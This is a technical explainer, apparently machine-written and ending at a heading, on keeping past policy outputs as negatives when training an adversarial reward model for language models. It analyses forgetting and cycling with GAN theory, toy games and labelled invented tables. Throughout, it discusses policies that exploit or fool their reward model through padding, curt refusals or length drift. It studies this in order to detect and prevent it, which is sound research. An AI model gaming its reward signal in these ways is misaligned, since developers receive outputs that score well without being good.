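# Replaying past model outputs when training a reward model, to prevent forgetting and cycling

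## Learning a reward from demonstrations while the policy changes

A reward model scores the responses of a second model, the policy, during training that makes high-scoring responses more likely. For language models, developers often fit the reward model to human judgements of which of two responses is better. Expert demonstrations can replace these judgements. They are responses by people or a stronger model that the policy should learn to match. The reward model learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's own responses, and its score serves as the reward. This is difficult because the policy changes at every step, which also changes the responses used to train the reward model.

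Suppose that a policy starts to pad its answers by repeating the question, adding disclaimers and restating its conclusion. The padded answers enter the reward model's training data with the label "not expert", the reward model scores padding lower, and after a few hundred steps the policy writes answers of normal length. From then on the training data contain no padding, because the policy no longer produces any. A thousand steps later the answers grow long again, then shrink, then grow once more. If the reward model has lost its ability to recognise padding, mixing old padded answers back into its training data is a sensible remedy. But the same pattern can have other causes, which replaying old answers would not fix. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports similar cycling in a language model, which rotated through a fixed set of strategies for fooling its reward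 model.

### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts for which demonstrations exist.
2. Let the current policy answer each prompt, usually several times.
3. Update the reward model so that it scores the demonstrations above the policy's answers.
4. Score the policy's answers with the reward model, and update the policy by reinforcement learning so that the better-scoring answers become more likely.

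The next round starts from the changed policy. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, sample eight answers per prompt and update the reward model before the policy, while Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, update the policy first. Both papers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for the policy step. GRPO groups the answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer becomes more or less probable depending on how its score compares with the others in its group.

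A negative is a response labeled "not expert" in step 3, usually one the policy wrote. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, policy answers that reach the same result as the expert count as positives, and the negatives include altered expert solutions as well as the policy's wrong answers.

The standard loss for step 3 is the cross-entropy of a two-class classifier:

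$$L_t(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_E(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log D_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim q_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\big(1-D_\phi(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the prompt set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a response. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, outputs $D_\phi(x,y)$, the probability it assigns to an expert having written $y$. The distribution of expert demonstrations is $\pi_E$, and the distribution of negatives at step $t$ is $q_t$. Latest-only training sets $q_t = \pi_t$, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy.

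If the reward model gives a padded answer $D = 0.9$, that answer, as a negative, contributes $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$ to the second term of the loss. After updates have lowered $D$ to 0.1, it contributes about 0.11. A reward model that cannot distinguish demonstrations from negatives does best with $D = 0.5$ everywhere, for a total loss of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. A padded answer that is not in the batch contributes nothing, whatever its score.

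There are several ways to turn $D$ into a reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compares four of them on simulated robots, including $\log D$, $-\log(1-D)$ and the difference $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is the classifier's raw output before it is converted to a probability. The difference gives a reward of about 2.2 when $D = 0.9$ and about −2.2 when $D = 0.1$.

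Language-model work often replaces the cross-entropy with a pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_E)-r_\phi(x,y)\big)$, where $r_\phi$ is the raw score, $y_E$ the demonstration for prompt $x$, $y$ a negative for the same prompt, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The reward model then only has to rank the demonstration above the negative. Ye and colleagues tried both losses on a policy of 3 billion parameters, with GPT-4o grading the results. The policy scored 48.9 on their main test set with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with the cross-entropy, compared with 47.5 for plain supervised training on the demonstrations. The choice of loss evidently matters, but both losses still require a choice of where the negatives come from.

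### Why the negatives need refreshing

Ye and colleagues tested the simpler option of training the reward model only once, on answers from the starting policy. They first trained the policy for one epoch (one pass through the data) on demonstrations from GPT-5-Chat, then held it fixed while the reward model trained for two epochs on its outputs. Finally, they froze the reward model and trained the policy against it. After around 300 steps, the policy was writing excessively long answers, up to 1,300 tokens against a cap of 1,536. They saw no such drift over thousands of steps when the reward model kept training on the policy's latest answers.

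The frozen reward model was trained on answers from one particular policy, and the differences between those answers and GPT-5-Chat's were enough to lower its loss. It had no training examples of the far longer answers the policy later wrote, so it had not learned to score them low. This result is the best direct evidence for refreshing the negatives in language models. It does not show whether older negatives should also be kept, because the refreshed reward model was trained only on current answers. Length remained a concern even with refreshing. When the same group chose checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) for evaluation, they required an acceptable response length as well as a high score.

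A fixed reward model can work well enough if no policy trains against it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) contrasts its method, PARED, with an earlier one, Inverse-RLignment, on this point. Inverse-RLignment trains one fixed classifier and uses it to choose the best of several finished answers. This does not change the policy, so the classifier does not go out of date. PARED trains the policy on the learned reward and refits the reward model as the policy trains.

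The simplest version of the loop discards the old negatives when it generates new ones, but a loop can instead keep them in a replay buffer, a store of past policy outputs from which step 3 can draw some of its negatives. Ma and colleagues observe that the policy update needs answers from the current policy, but the reward model can still use valid comparisons from earlier ones. Their buffer therefore keeps each old answer with its prompt and demonstration, and the old answers affect the policy only through the reward model.

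In reinforcement learning, the term "replay buffer" has an older meaning and usually refers to a store of past experience for training the policy itself. Orsini and colleagues found that never erasing anything from this kind of buffer was better in most of their environments, but we can infer little from that about how long to keep negatives for a reward model.

### Generative adversarial networks, imitation learning and self-play

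The loop descends from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. The two are trained alternately, with the generator learning to make the discriminator misclassify its samples. In theory, training converges when the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The convergence proof assumes that at every step the discriminator reaches its optimum and the generator changes only a little. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step, and they warned that the generator can collapse onto a few outputs if it trains too long without a discriminator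 update. They also noted that keeping the negatives fixed can slow learning. In noise-contrastive estimation, an earlier technique that draws its negatives from a fixed noise distribution, learning slows dramatically once the model is even roughly right about a few of the variables.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to learning behaviour from demonstrations. In their method, GAIL, the discriminator compares the expert's states and actions with those of the policy, and the policy trains by reinforcement learning on the discriminator's output. Each iteration samples new trajectories from the current policy and uses only those as negatives, so the original GAIL is latest-only training. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function". It provides a direction for improving the current policy, and their algorithm does not require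 it to stay correct about behaviour the policy no longer produces. In GAIL, $D$ is the probability that the expert did *not* produce the behaviour, the reverse of the convention above.

The parts correspond as follows.

| | Policy | Reward model | Demonstrations | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Generator | Discriminator | Real data | The generator's current samples |
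| GAIL (Ho and Ermon) | Policy | Discriminator | Expert states and actions | States and actions from the current policy |
| Language-model distillation (Ye and colleagues) | Student model | Discriminator | Responses of a teacher model | The student's current responses |

GANs and language models differ in how they learn from a score, which matters when applying results from one field to the other. A GAN's generator can follow the discriminator's gradient directly, since a small change in a pixel makes a small change in the score. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a language model gets one number for a whole answer and has to find better answers by sampling, shifting probability only among the answers it tries.

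In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. The adversarial loop is similar, except that one player, the policy, produces answers and the other, the reward model, classifies them. Keeping old policy outputs as negatives corresponds to keeping earlier copies of an opponent to practise against.

### Forgetting and cycling

Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, an effect known since the late 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. Training on the new task changes the parameters that encoded the old one, and no old examples are present to counteract the change. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies this to the GAN discriminator, which learns to tell real data from the generator's outputs. Those outputs change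 as the generator trains, so the discriminator in effect faces a sequence of tasks. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018) adds that this shift in the data is adversarial, because the generator trains to produce whatever the discriminator currently gets wrong.

A reward model forgets when it loses the ability to penalise a failure it once penalised. For example, it has forgotten how to penalise padding if it once scored the demonstrations well above a fixed set of old padded answers to the same prompts and no longer does. This definition depends only on the reward model, so one can check for forgetting on stored text without running a policy.

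Cycling means that the policy repeatedly returns to a failure it had abandoned. One can detect this from the policy's answers, without examining the reward model, for example by tracking the share of answers that are padded at each step.

Forgetting and cycling can occur together. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified fake samples that the generator had produced at iteration 3,000 as real, which shows forgetting. The generator's samples also kept cycling around the circle indefinitely. Liang and colleagues saw the same circular motion and conjectured that forgetting makes it possible, because the generator can return to an old region once the discriminator no longer recognises it. That is plausible, but seeing both in one run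 does not establish that forgetting causes cycling.

In a language model, forgetting could occur without cycling. The reward model may come to score padding highly when the policy almost never pads. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, so the error may go unnoticed until training ends. It would still do damage if someone later used that reward model to train another policy, or to choose among answers from a model that does pad.

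Cycling can follow from the way the two players in a GAN react to each other, but this does not cleanly separate it from forgetting. Nagarajan and Kolter, whom Thanh-Tung and Tran cite, proved that the players in one variant, the Wasserstein GAN, circle around their equilibrium instead of settling on it. However, the discriminator also changes during the cycle, and may stop penalising the same outputs it penalised half a cycle earlier.

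GRPO's relative scoring gives a cleaner example. Suppose the demonstrations score +2 and padded answers −1, and the policy shifts from padding to curt refusals, which the reward model has not yet learned to penalise. Once the reward model learns to penalise them, refusals drop to −3. A group of four padded answers and four refusals now has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Each padded answer gets an advantage of +1 and each refusal −1, so the policy goes back to padding. If the reward model then lowers padding to −5 and leaves refusals at −3, the policy returns to refusals, and so on. The reward model scores padding far below the demonstrations throughout, and does the same for refusals once it has learned to penalise them.

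The reward formula alone can also favour length. Because $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, a policy that receives it at every time step gains by prolonging the episode, while $\log D$ is always negative and favours stopping early. In tasks where episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour, Orsini and colleagues found that $-\log(1-D)$ often did best and $\log D$ worst. They suspected that much of the apparent learning came from this bias rather than from imitation. A reward model that scores a whole answer once avoids the problem, but one that gives a reward at every token or reasoning step does not. If padding returns under a per-token or per-step reward, the formula should be checked first, because replaying old padded answers would not remove the incentive.

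## Why training on the latest outputs alone can bring old failures back

A policy can return to an abandoned failure for two reasons. The first is that the reward model stops receiving examples of the failure, so nothing in its training keeps the failure's score low. The second is that the reward model and the policy overcorrect in response to each other, so the policy swings past the right behaviour and back again even though the reward model has lost no information. Replay supplies the missing examples, but it does much less to prevent overcorrection and can even make the swings larger.

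### The region the loss does not cover

Fix a prompt, and write $p_E(y)$ for the probability that the expert gives response $y$. Under latest-only training, the cross-entropy loss for that prompt is a sum over all possible responses:

$$L_t = -\sum_y \big[\,p_E(y)\log D(y) + \pi_t(y)\log(1-D(y))\,\big]$$

Suppose the reward model is flexible enough to set $D(y)$ separately for every response. It can then minimise each term on its own. Setting the derivative of one term to zero gives $p_E(y)/D(y) = \pi_t(y)/(1-D(y))$, and solving for $D(y)$ gives the optimal discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues derived:

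$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+\pi_t(y)}$$

If the expert gives a response 2% of the time and the policy gives it 18% of the time, the optimal score is 0.1. If the policy cuts back to 2%, the optimal score rises to 0.5. For a failure that the expert never produces, the numerator is zero, so the optimal score is 0 as long as the policy produces the failure even rarely. Once the policy stops producing it, the formula becomes 0/0, because the failure no longer contributes to the loss, whatever score it gets.

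Goodfellow and colleagues exclude outputs that neither side produces from their derivation, remarking that the discriminator "does not need to be defined" there. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) warns that points never visited in training "have undefined behavior". That is harmless while the policy stays fixed, but the policy's next update may move it into this region. The original convergence proof avoids the problem by assuming that each policy update improves the value of the game after the discriminator has readjusted. A policy that goes back to padding because of a stray high score makes that value worse, which violates the assumption.

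A language model gives almost any text some probability, so $\pi_t(y)$ rarely reaches exactly zero. But the reward model has no access to these probabilities. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that, in practice, the discriminator is trained on a finite set of samples. If a batch has 2,048 policy answers, eight for each of 256 prompts, and the policy pads one answer in 10,000, fewer than one batch in five contains a padded answer. If the policy pads one in a million, about one batch in 500 does. In the other batches, the scores of padded answers change only as a side effect of updates for other answers.

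### Why the score may rise

These side effects could just as well lower the score, which would do no harm, but Thanh-Tung and Tran give a reason to expect a rise. They studied a GAN with one real data point, at 0, and one fake point. The discriminator had a hidden layer, so it could represent a peak. They proved that the discriminator that best separates the real point from the current fake is still monotonic. Its score rises from the fake point to the real one and does not fall beyond the real point, where older fakes may lie.

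Length works in the same way. If the demonstrations are 300 tokens long and the policy has overcorrected to 150, the rule "longer is better" separates the two perfectly. A reward model that has learned this rule may score a padded 900-token answer above the demonstrations. When Thanh-Tung and Tran kept one old fake from the other side of the real point in the training set, the discriminator scored the real point highest by iteration 10, and only a small fluctuation remained.

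The drift also appears in larger networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked the scores of fixed fake images between iterations 10,000 and 200,000 of ordinary GAN training. Each image's score varied seemingly at random. In a harsher test, Liang and colleagues sampled 70,000 fake digits at regular intervals while a GAN trained, then trained a single new discriminator to convergence on each set in turn, without the earlier sets. After each move to a new set, its accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply. They acknowledge that GANs don't normally train this way. A discriminator that takes only a step or two between generator updates has less chance to overwrite what it has learned, so the test probably exaggerates the speed of forgetting.

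For language models, the closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements instead of demonstrations. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy through four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They then trained a new, much smaller reward model on the latest preferences alone, on all preferences so far, or on a fixed-size sample of all preferences so far. Policies trained with all the preferences scored by far the best on the large reward model.

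Each small reward model started from the same base checkpoint, so it had no training from earlier rounds to forget. The old data must have helped in some other way. It may have covered regions that the latest answers no longer did, or it may have helped by adding quantity, since by the fourth round the combined dataset was four times as large. The fixed-size sample kept quantity constant, and it gave the worst results of all when each policy also started from the previous one, which makes it hard to attribute the benefit to coverage alone.

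### Three failures that return forever

A small example shows how leaving past failures out of training could cause endless cycling. Suppose a policy can fool its reward model in three ways. Failures A, B and C start with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the best honest answer always scores 0.52. In each round, the policy uses the option with the highest score. If that option is a failure, training lowers its score to 0.1. The score of each failure absent from the batch moves halfway back to its starting value. The table gives the scores at the start of each round, first for latest-only training and then for training that keeps every past failure in the batch.

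| Round | A, B, C (latest only) | Policy uses | A, B, C (all past failures kept) | Policy uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | A |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.70 | B | 0.10, 0.80, 0.70 | B |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 | C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | C |
| 4 | 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 | A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Honest answer |
| 5 | 0.10, 0.625, 0.40 | B | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Honest answer |
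| 6 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.55 | C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Honest answer |
| 7 | 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 | A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Honest answer |

If the reward model trains only on the latest outputs, its scores in round 7 are the same as in round 4, so the policy cycles through A, B and C indefinitely. If the batch includes every past failure, the policy produces honest outputs from round 4 onward.

The result depends heavily on the rate of recovery. If absent failures recover more than about 45% of the distance per round, one of them always beats the honest answer. At 40%, the policy first gives the honest answer in round 6. At 1%, it stays honest from round 4 to round 76, and A returns in round 77. A developer who stopped the 1% run at round 50 would see no cycling and might conclude that latest-only training was safe. Developers can't work out the recovery rate from the loss, because the loss doesn't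 constrain the scores of absent failures. The rate depends on the network, the learning rate and the other examples in the batch.

Any recovery rate above zero eventually brings a failure back, because all three failures are assumed to recover towards scores above 0.52. That assumption is strong. If a reward model learned to score C low for good reasons, C's score might rise only to 0.4, and C would then never return. The number of failures also matters, because each one's score recovers while the policy is producing the others. With only A and B, and a recovery rate of one half, the policy gives honest answers in every third round.

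The policy in the example also finds the highest-scoring option immediately. A real policy has to sample a failure before reinforcement learning can reinforce it, so an old failure may take much longer to return. The right-hand side of the table assumes that the reward model can keep the scores of all the old failures at 0.1 without lowering the score of the honest answer.

### Rotation when nothing is missing

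The policy and the reward model can also cycle when the data has no gaps. The simplest case is a game in which one player picks $x$ to make $xy$ small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. (Here $x$ and $y$ are numbers, not a prompt and a response.) Let $x$ be the amount by which the policy's answers exceed the expert's length, in hundreds of tokens, and $y$ the reward model's penalty on length. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where the answers match the expert's length and the reward model has no preference about length.

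With a step size of 0.5, a gradient step changes $x$ by $-0.5y$ and $y$ by $+0.5x$. If both players move simultaneously, each uses the other's old value. In the training loop described earlier, they alternate, and the reward model moves first. Both versions below start with no penalty and answers that are 100 tokens too long.

| Step | Simultaneous: $x$, $y$ | Distance from solution | Alternating: $x$, $y$ | Distance from solution |
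|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75, 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.31, 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.25, 1.38 | 1.40 | −0.20, 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 4 | −0.44, 1.50 | 1.56 | −0.67, 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 5 | −1.19, 1.28 | 1.75 | −0.97, 0.60 | 1.13 |
| 6 | −1.83, 0.69 | 1.95 | −1.02, 0.11 | 1.03 |

In the alternating version, the penalty keeps growing while the answers are too long, so it is close to its peak when the length is right. The answers therefore overshoot, and by step 6 they are 102 tokens too short. The penalty then turns into a bonus for length, and the answers grow again. The distance from the solution stays between about 0.89 and 1.15 forever. With simultaneous steps, the distance grows by 12% each step. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows that in the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is a circle.

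In the alternating version, $y$ is always half the sum of every excess the policy has shown so far, so the first batch counts as much as the latest and the reward model has lost no information. Once $y$ turns negative, the reward model scores stored padded answers above the demonstrations, so a check on those answers would still register forgetting, even though a lack of old data did not cause the change.

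Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same motion in a minimal GAN, the Dirac-GAN. All real data lie at 0, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope $\psi$. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant. Updating $\theta$ and $\psi$ simultaneously moves them outwards at any learning rate, while alternating the updates led to stable cycles in their experiments. They explain that nothing pushes the discriminator's slope towards zero when the generator is on the real data, even if it starts there.

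The pairwise loss common in language-model work does not prevent cycling. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeats the analysis with a pairwise loss and gets the same gradients, so training again "runs in circles and never converges".

GRPO's normalisation does not remove the rotation either. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so a small length penalty gives the shorter answers the same advantage as a large penalty would. The policy's updates then depend only on the sign of $y$, and $x$ falls at a steady rate while $y$ is positive and rises at that rate while $y$ is negative. With both rates set to 1 and infinitely small steps, $x^2/2+|y|$ stays constant, so $x$ and $y$ again trace a closed loop around the solution.

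How far this applies to language models is less clear. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the original GAN converges near the solution, with small enough steps, if the real and generated data are spread out over the whole space. The Dirac-GAN violates this condition because its data sit at single points. Mescheder and colleagues add that convergence can still be very slow if the data meet the condition but are almost concentrated. Expert responses to a prompt are a tiny part of all possible texts, which looks more like the Dirac-GAN, but neither analysis covers discrete data such as text.

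The real game is also not exactly zero-sum. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats training as a game in which the reward model and the policy have separate objectives, and it limits how far the policy may move from a reference model. Adding a penalty of this kind to the $xy$ game acts like friction and makes the path spiral in towards the solution, though a weak penalty may allow many swings first.

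### Players with perfect memory

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that rotation is not limited to one-parameter models. In the paper's setting, each player keeps a running total of how well every option would have done against everything the opponent has played, and favours the options with the highest totals. A smoothing term keeps the player from putting all its weight on one option. On average, no player does much worse than it would have done by always playing the option that was best in hindsight.

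If a two-player zero-sum game has a solution in which both players mix all their options, almost every path of the players' strategies provably returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Matching pennies is an example. Each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only solution is for both to choose at random. The proof shows that the dynamics preserve volume, so a cloud of starting points can never shrink to a single point, and that a certain combination of the two players' cumulative payoffs never changes, which keeps the paths from escaping to infinity. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that the paths return. The current strategies keep circling, but their average over time converges, and self-play methods make use of that average.

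In the same theory, though, options that appear in no solution die out, and the circling continues only among the rest. If the only solution is one fixed option for each player, play converges to it.

For a policy learning from demonstrations, this suggests that a reward model with full memory should eventually eliminate padding that the expert never writes. It may not stop the policy from alternating between too many bulleted lists and too few, because the expert uses some lists, so they are part of the solution. In the three-failure example, full memory is enough because the policy has a single honest answer to settle on. But the theorems assume continuous time and players who learn how well every option would have done. A language model learns only about the answers it samples, so the distinction is a reasonable but unproven guess about training runs.

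### What replay can do about each cause

If missing examples are the cause, the scores of stored failures should rise gradually while the policy is producing other outputs, before it returns to those failures. Replay should prevent this because including old failures in the batch puts their terms back into the loss, so the optimal score is again 0 for any failure that the buffer still contains and the expert never produces. A smaller learning rate would only delay the policy's return to old failures.

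With rotation, by contrast, the policy should swing between opposite errors, such as answers that are too long and too short, and the reward model's correction would be strongest around when the answers are right. Replay can make these swings larger, as the $xy$ game shows. Suppose half of each update to $y$ comes from the current $x$ and half from the average of all earlier values of $x$, with alternating steps as before. On the first swing, the answers become 212 tokens too short, compared with 102 without replay. The old negatives are mostly too long, so they keep raising the penalty after the current answers have become too short.

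This reward model can score longer answers higher or shorter ones higher, but it can't score 300-token answers above both. The discriminator with a hidden layer in Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiment could represent such a peak, and a single old fake on the other side of the real point was enough to damp the oscillation. Replay may therefore reduce rotation if the reward model can represent a peak at the expert's behaviour and the buffer holds failures from both sides of it. Even then, Mertikopoulos and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect the remaining movement to stop. Wolf and colleagues found that some overoptimisation, meaning a policy that exploits errors in its reward model, remained after four rounds even when they kept all the data. This is compatible with continued rotation, but they did not test whether rotation was responsible.

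### Would a large pretrained reward model forget?

One could object that all of this comes from toy games and small networks. The largest reward model that Wolf and colleagues trained had 160 million parameters. A large pretrained language model already represents length, repetition and evasiveness before it is trained on any negatives, so it might learn what expert answers have in common and apply this to failures that are no longer in the batch. In the three-failure example, penalising any one failure would then also lower the scores towards which all three recover, and the cycling would end if all of those scores fell below 0.52.

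Thanh-Tung and Tran's account of forgetting partly supports the objection. They argue that new training overwrites old knowledge when the two tasks need different knowledge. If the same features separate the real data from every fake, training on the latest fakes keeps those features in use. Architecture also mattered in their experiments. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, a convolutional network forgot less than a simpler fully connected network had on digits. On CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied, the convolutional network also failed, and training did not converge. So a better model may help but still not be good enough for harder data. In Ye and colleagues' long run, which trained a language model's reward model on the latest answers alone, length did not drift, as we would expect if the objection is right.

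Pretraining does not always prevent forgetting, though. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies models of about 7 billion parameters that lose safety behaviour when fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds substantially less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and model families. It attributes the difference mainly to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own current outputs as training data. *RL's Razor* (2025) also finds considerable forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, and reports that the amount can be predicted from the KL divergence, a measure of how far fine-tuning has moved the model's output distribution.

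All three studies measured models that write text, and a reward model may behave differently. A reward model learns by supervised classification on answers another model wrote, so whatever protects the policy during reinforcement learning probably does not protect the reward model. The link with KL divergence is more encouraging, because if something similar holds for reward models, one that needs only small changes to recognise each new failure would forget little, and pretraining should make those changes smaller.

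The objection also holds only if the reward model generalises in the right direction. If the model learns from padded answers that experts write briefly, it will score curt refusals higher. If it later learns from those refusals that experts write at length, it will score padded answers higher. A large model may learn such rules from fewer examples than a small one, which could make the swings faster. Pretraining is therefore most likely to help with failures that share a flaw, such as repetition and needless disclaimers, and least likely to help with failures that err in opposite directions. Neither rule would fit a batch that contained old examples of both kinds of error.

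## How to test a training run for forgetting and for cycling

Scoring the policy's old outputs with later reward models reveals forgetting, and examining what the policy writes reveals cycling. A reward curve that rises and falls is not enough to establish either problem. The five steps below measure forgetting and cycling separately, then test whether one causes the other. The first three steps need only saved files and some extra scoring, while the last two need new training.

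### Step 1: Save outputs from every checkpoint

The test uses a fixed set of prompts that have demonstrations and are kept out of all training. If the prompts were also in the training data, a reward model that used replay might score the policy's old answers correctly just because it had memorised them. At each checkpoint, the policy answers every prompt with the same sampling settings, and the answers are stored with a copy of the reward model.

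About 500 prompts are enough to detect large effects. With that many, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for an accuracy of 95% and about 4 points for an accuracy of 52%. Extra answers to the same prompt add less information than extra prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to share faults.

Checkpoints also need to be less than one cycle apart. Suppose the policy pads most of its answers at steps 500, 1,500 and 2,500, and almost none at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Checkpoints saved only at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 would make the padding look constant, while checkpoints saved only at 1,000 and 2,000 would show almost none. Four or more checkpoints per cycle of the reward curve would reveal the pattern.

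### Step 2: Score old outputs with later reward models

Next, score each stored set of answers with the reward models from the same round and every later round. For each combination, record how often the reward model ranks the demonstration above the policy's answer, where chance is 50%. Counting the answers with $D$ below 0.5 is less reliable, because that count changes if all the scores drift upwards together, even when the ranking stays the same.

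The result is a table with a row for each reward model and a column for each round of policy outputs. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed this kind of table for models that learn a series of tasks. Liang and colleagues applied the idea to discriminators, and the paper on ColdGANs, a method for training text generators, also scored past outputs.

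Each of the two tables below gives invented accuracy figures, in per cent, for three rounds of training. In the first run, the reward model forgets.

| Invented run with forgetting | Round-1 outputs | Round-2 outputs | Round-3 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model after round 1 | 95 | 61 | 55 |
| Reward model after round 2 | 70 | 94 | 62 |
| Reward model after round 3 | 52 | 71 | 93 |

The second run is healthy.

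| Invented healthy run | Round-1 outputs | Round-2 outputs | Round-3 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model after round 1 | 95 | 61 | 58 |
| Reward model after round 2 | 93 | 94 | 66 |
| Reward model after round 3 | 92 | 93 | 93 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each reward model's accuracy on the outputs of its own round. These accuracies are 95, 94 and 93 in both runs, so a developer who logs only accuracy on current outputs would see no difference between the runs.

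Forgetting appears as a drop in accuracy down a column. In the first run, accuracy on round-1 outputs falls from 95 to 70 to 52, which is close to guessing. In the healthy run it goes from 95 to 93 to 92, a drop small enough to be noise with 500 prompts. The numbers above the diagonal measure how well a reward model handles outputs that the policy has not yet produced. They are low in both runs, as expected if the policy keeps finding new ways to score well.

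Lopez-Paz and Ranzato summarise the table with a number called backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $R_{i,j}$ is the reward model's accuracy on the outputs of round $j$ after round $i$. The first run has a backward transfer of $\big((52-95)+(71-94)\big)/2=-33$ points, and the healthy run has −2.

This formula can miss forgetting because it uses only the first and last accuracies in each column. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) instead subtracts the current accuracy from the best past accuracy. In the paper's example, accuracy on a task goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, so this measure gives a loss of 0.3, while the first-to-last comparison gives 0.2. Both measures can miss forgetting in a run that cycles. If a column reads 95, 52, 94, the reward model has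 forgotten the failure and relearned it, but both measures give a loss of only 1 point. Plotting the whole column is therefore better.

The lower-left part of the table matters most, since it pairs old outputs with late reward models. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) paired 20 saved generators with 20 saved discriminators from one run and showed that they could rank the generators without the pairs from distant checkpoints. This test needs those distant pairs. With 20 checkpoints, the diagonal and the cells below it total 210, which requires 105,000 scored answers at 500 per cell. A run that samples 2,048 answers per step scores that many in about 51 steps.

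Accuracy may also fall for reasons other than forgetting. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that differences in accuracy do not distinguish forgetting from confusion between similar classes. Some round-1 answers may be nearly as good as the demonstrations, and a later reward model could rank those pairs differently without having forgotten any failure. Calculating accuracy separately for each type of failure, such as padded answers or refusals, helps to rule this out.

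### Step 3: Track each type of failure over time

The tester reads answers from several checkpoints, lists the failures that occur, and labels every stored answer for those failures. Simple rules can catch some failures, such as answers more than twice as long as the demonstration. Detecting evasiveness requires a person or a language model with written criteria. The criteria must stay the same throughout the run, and the reward model under test should not do the labelling.

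The next step is to plot the share of answers with each type of failure, because the total failure rate can hide cycling. If padding falls from 60% to 5% of answers while curt refusals rise from 5% to 60%, the total stays at 65%. Cycling also requires a type of failure to return repeatedly. If it nearly disappears and comes back once, that may be a coincidence, but three such returns are hard to explain that way.

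Plotting the scores of stored padded answers on the same time axis shows whether they rise before padding returns, as they would if the reward model were forgetting. If the scores stay far below those of the demonstrations even as padding returns, as in the earlier GRPO example, forgetting did not cause the return.

### Step 4: Retrain a fresh reward model on all the data

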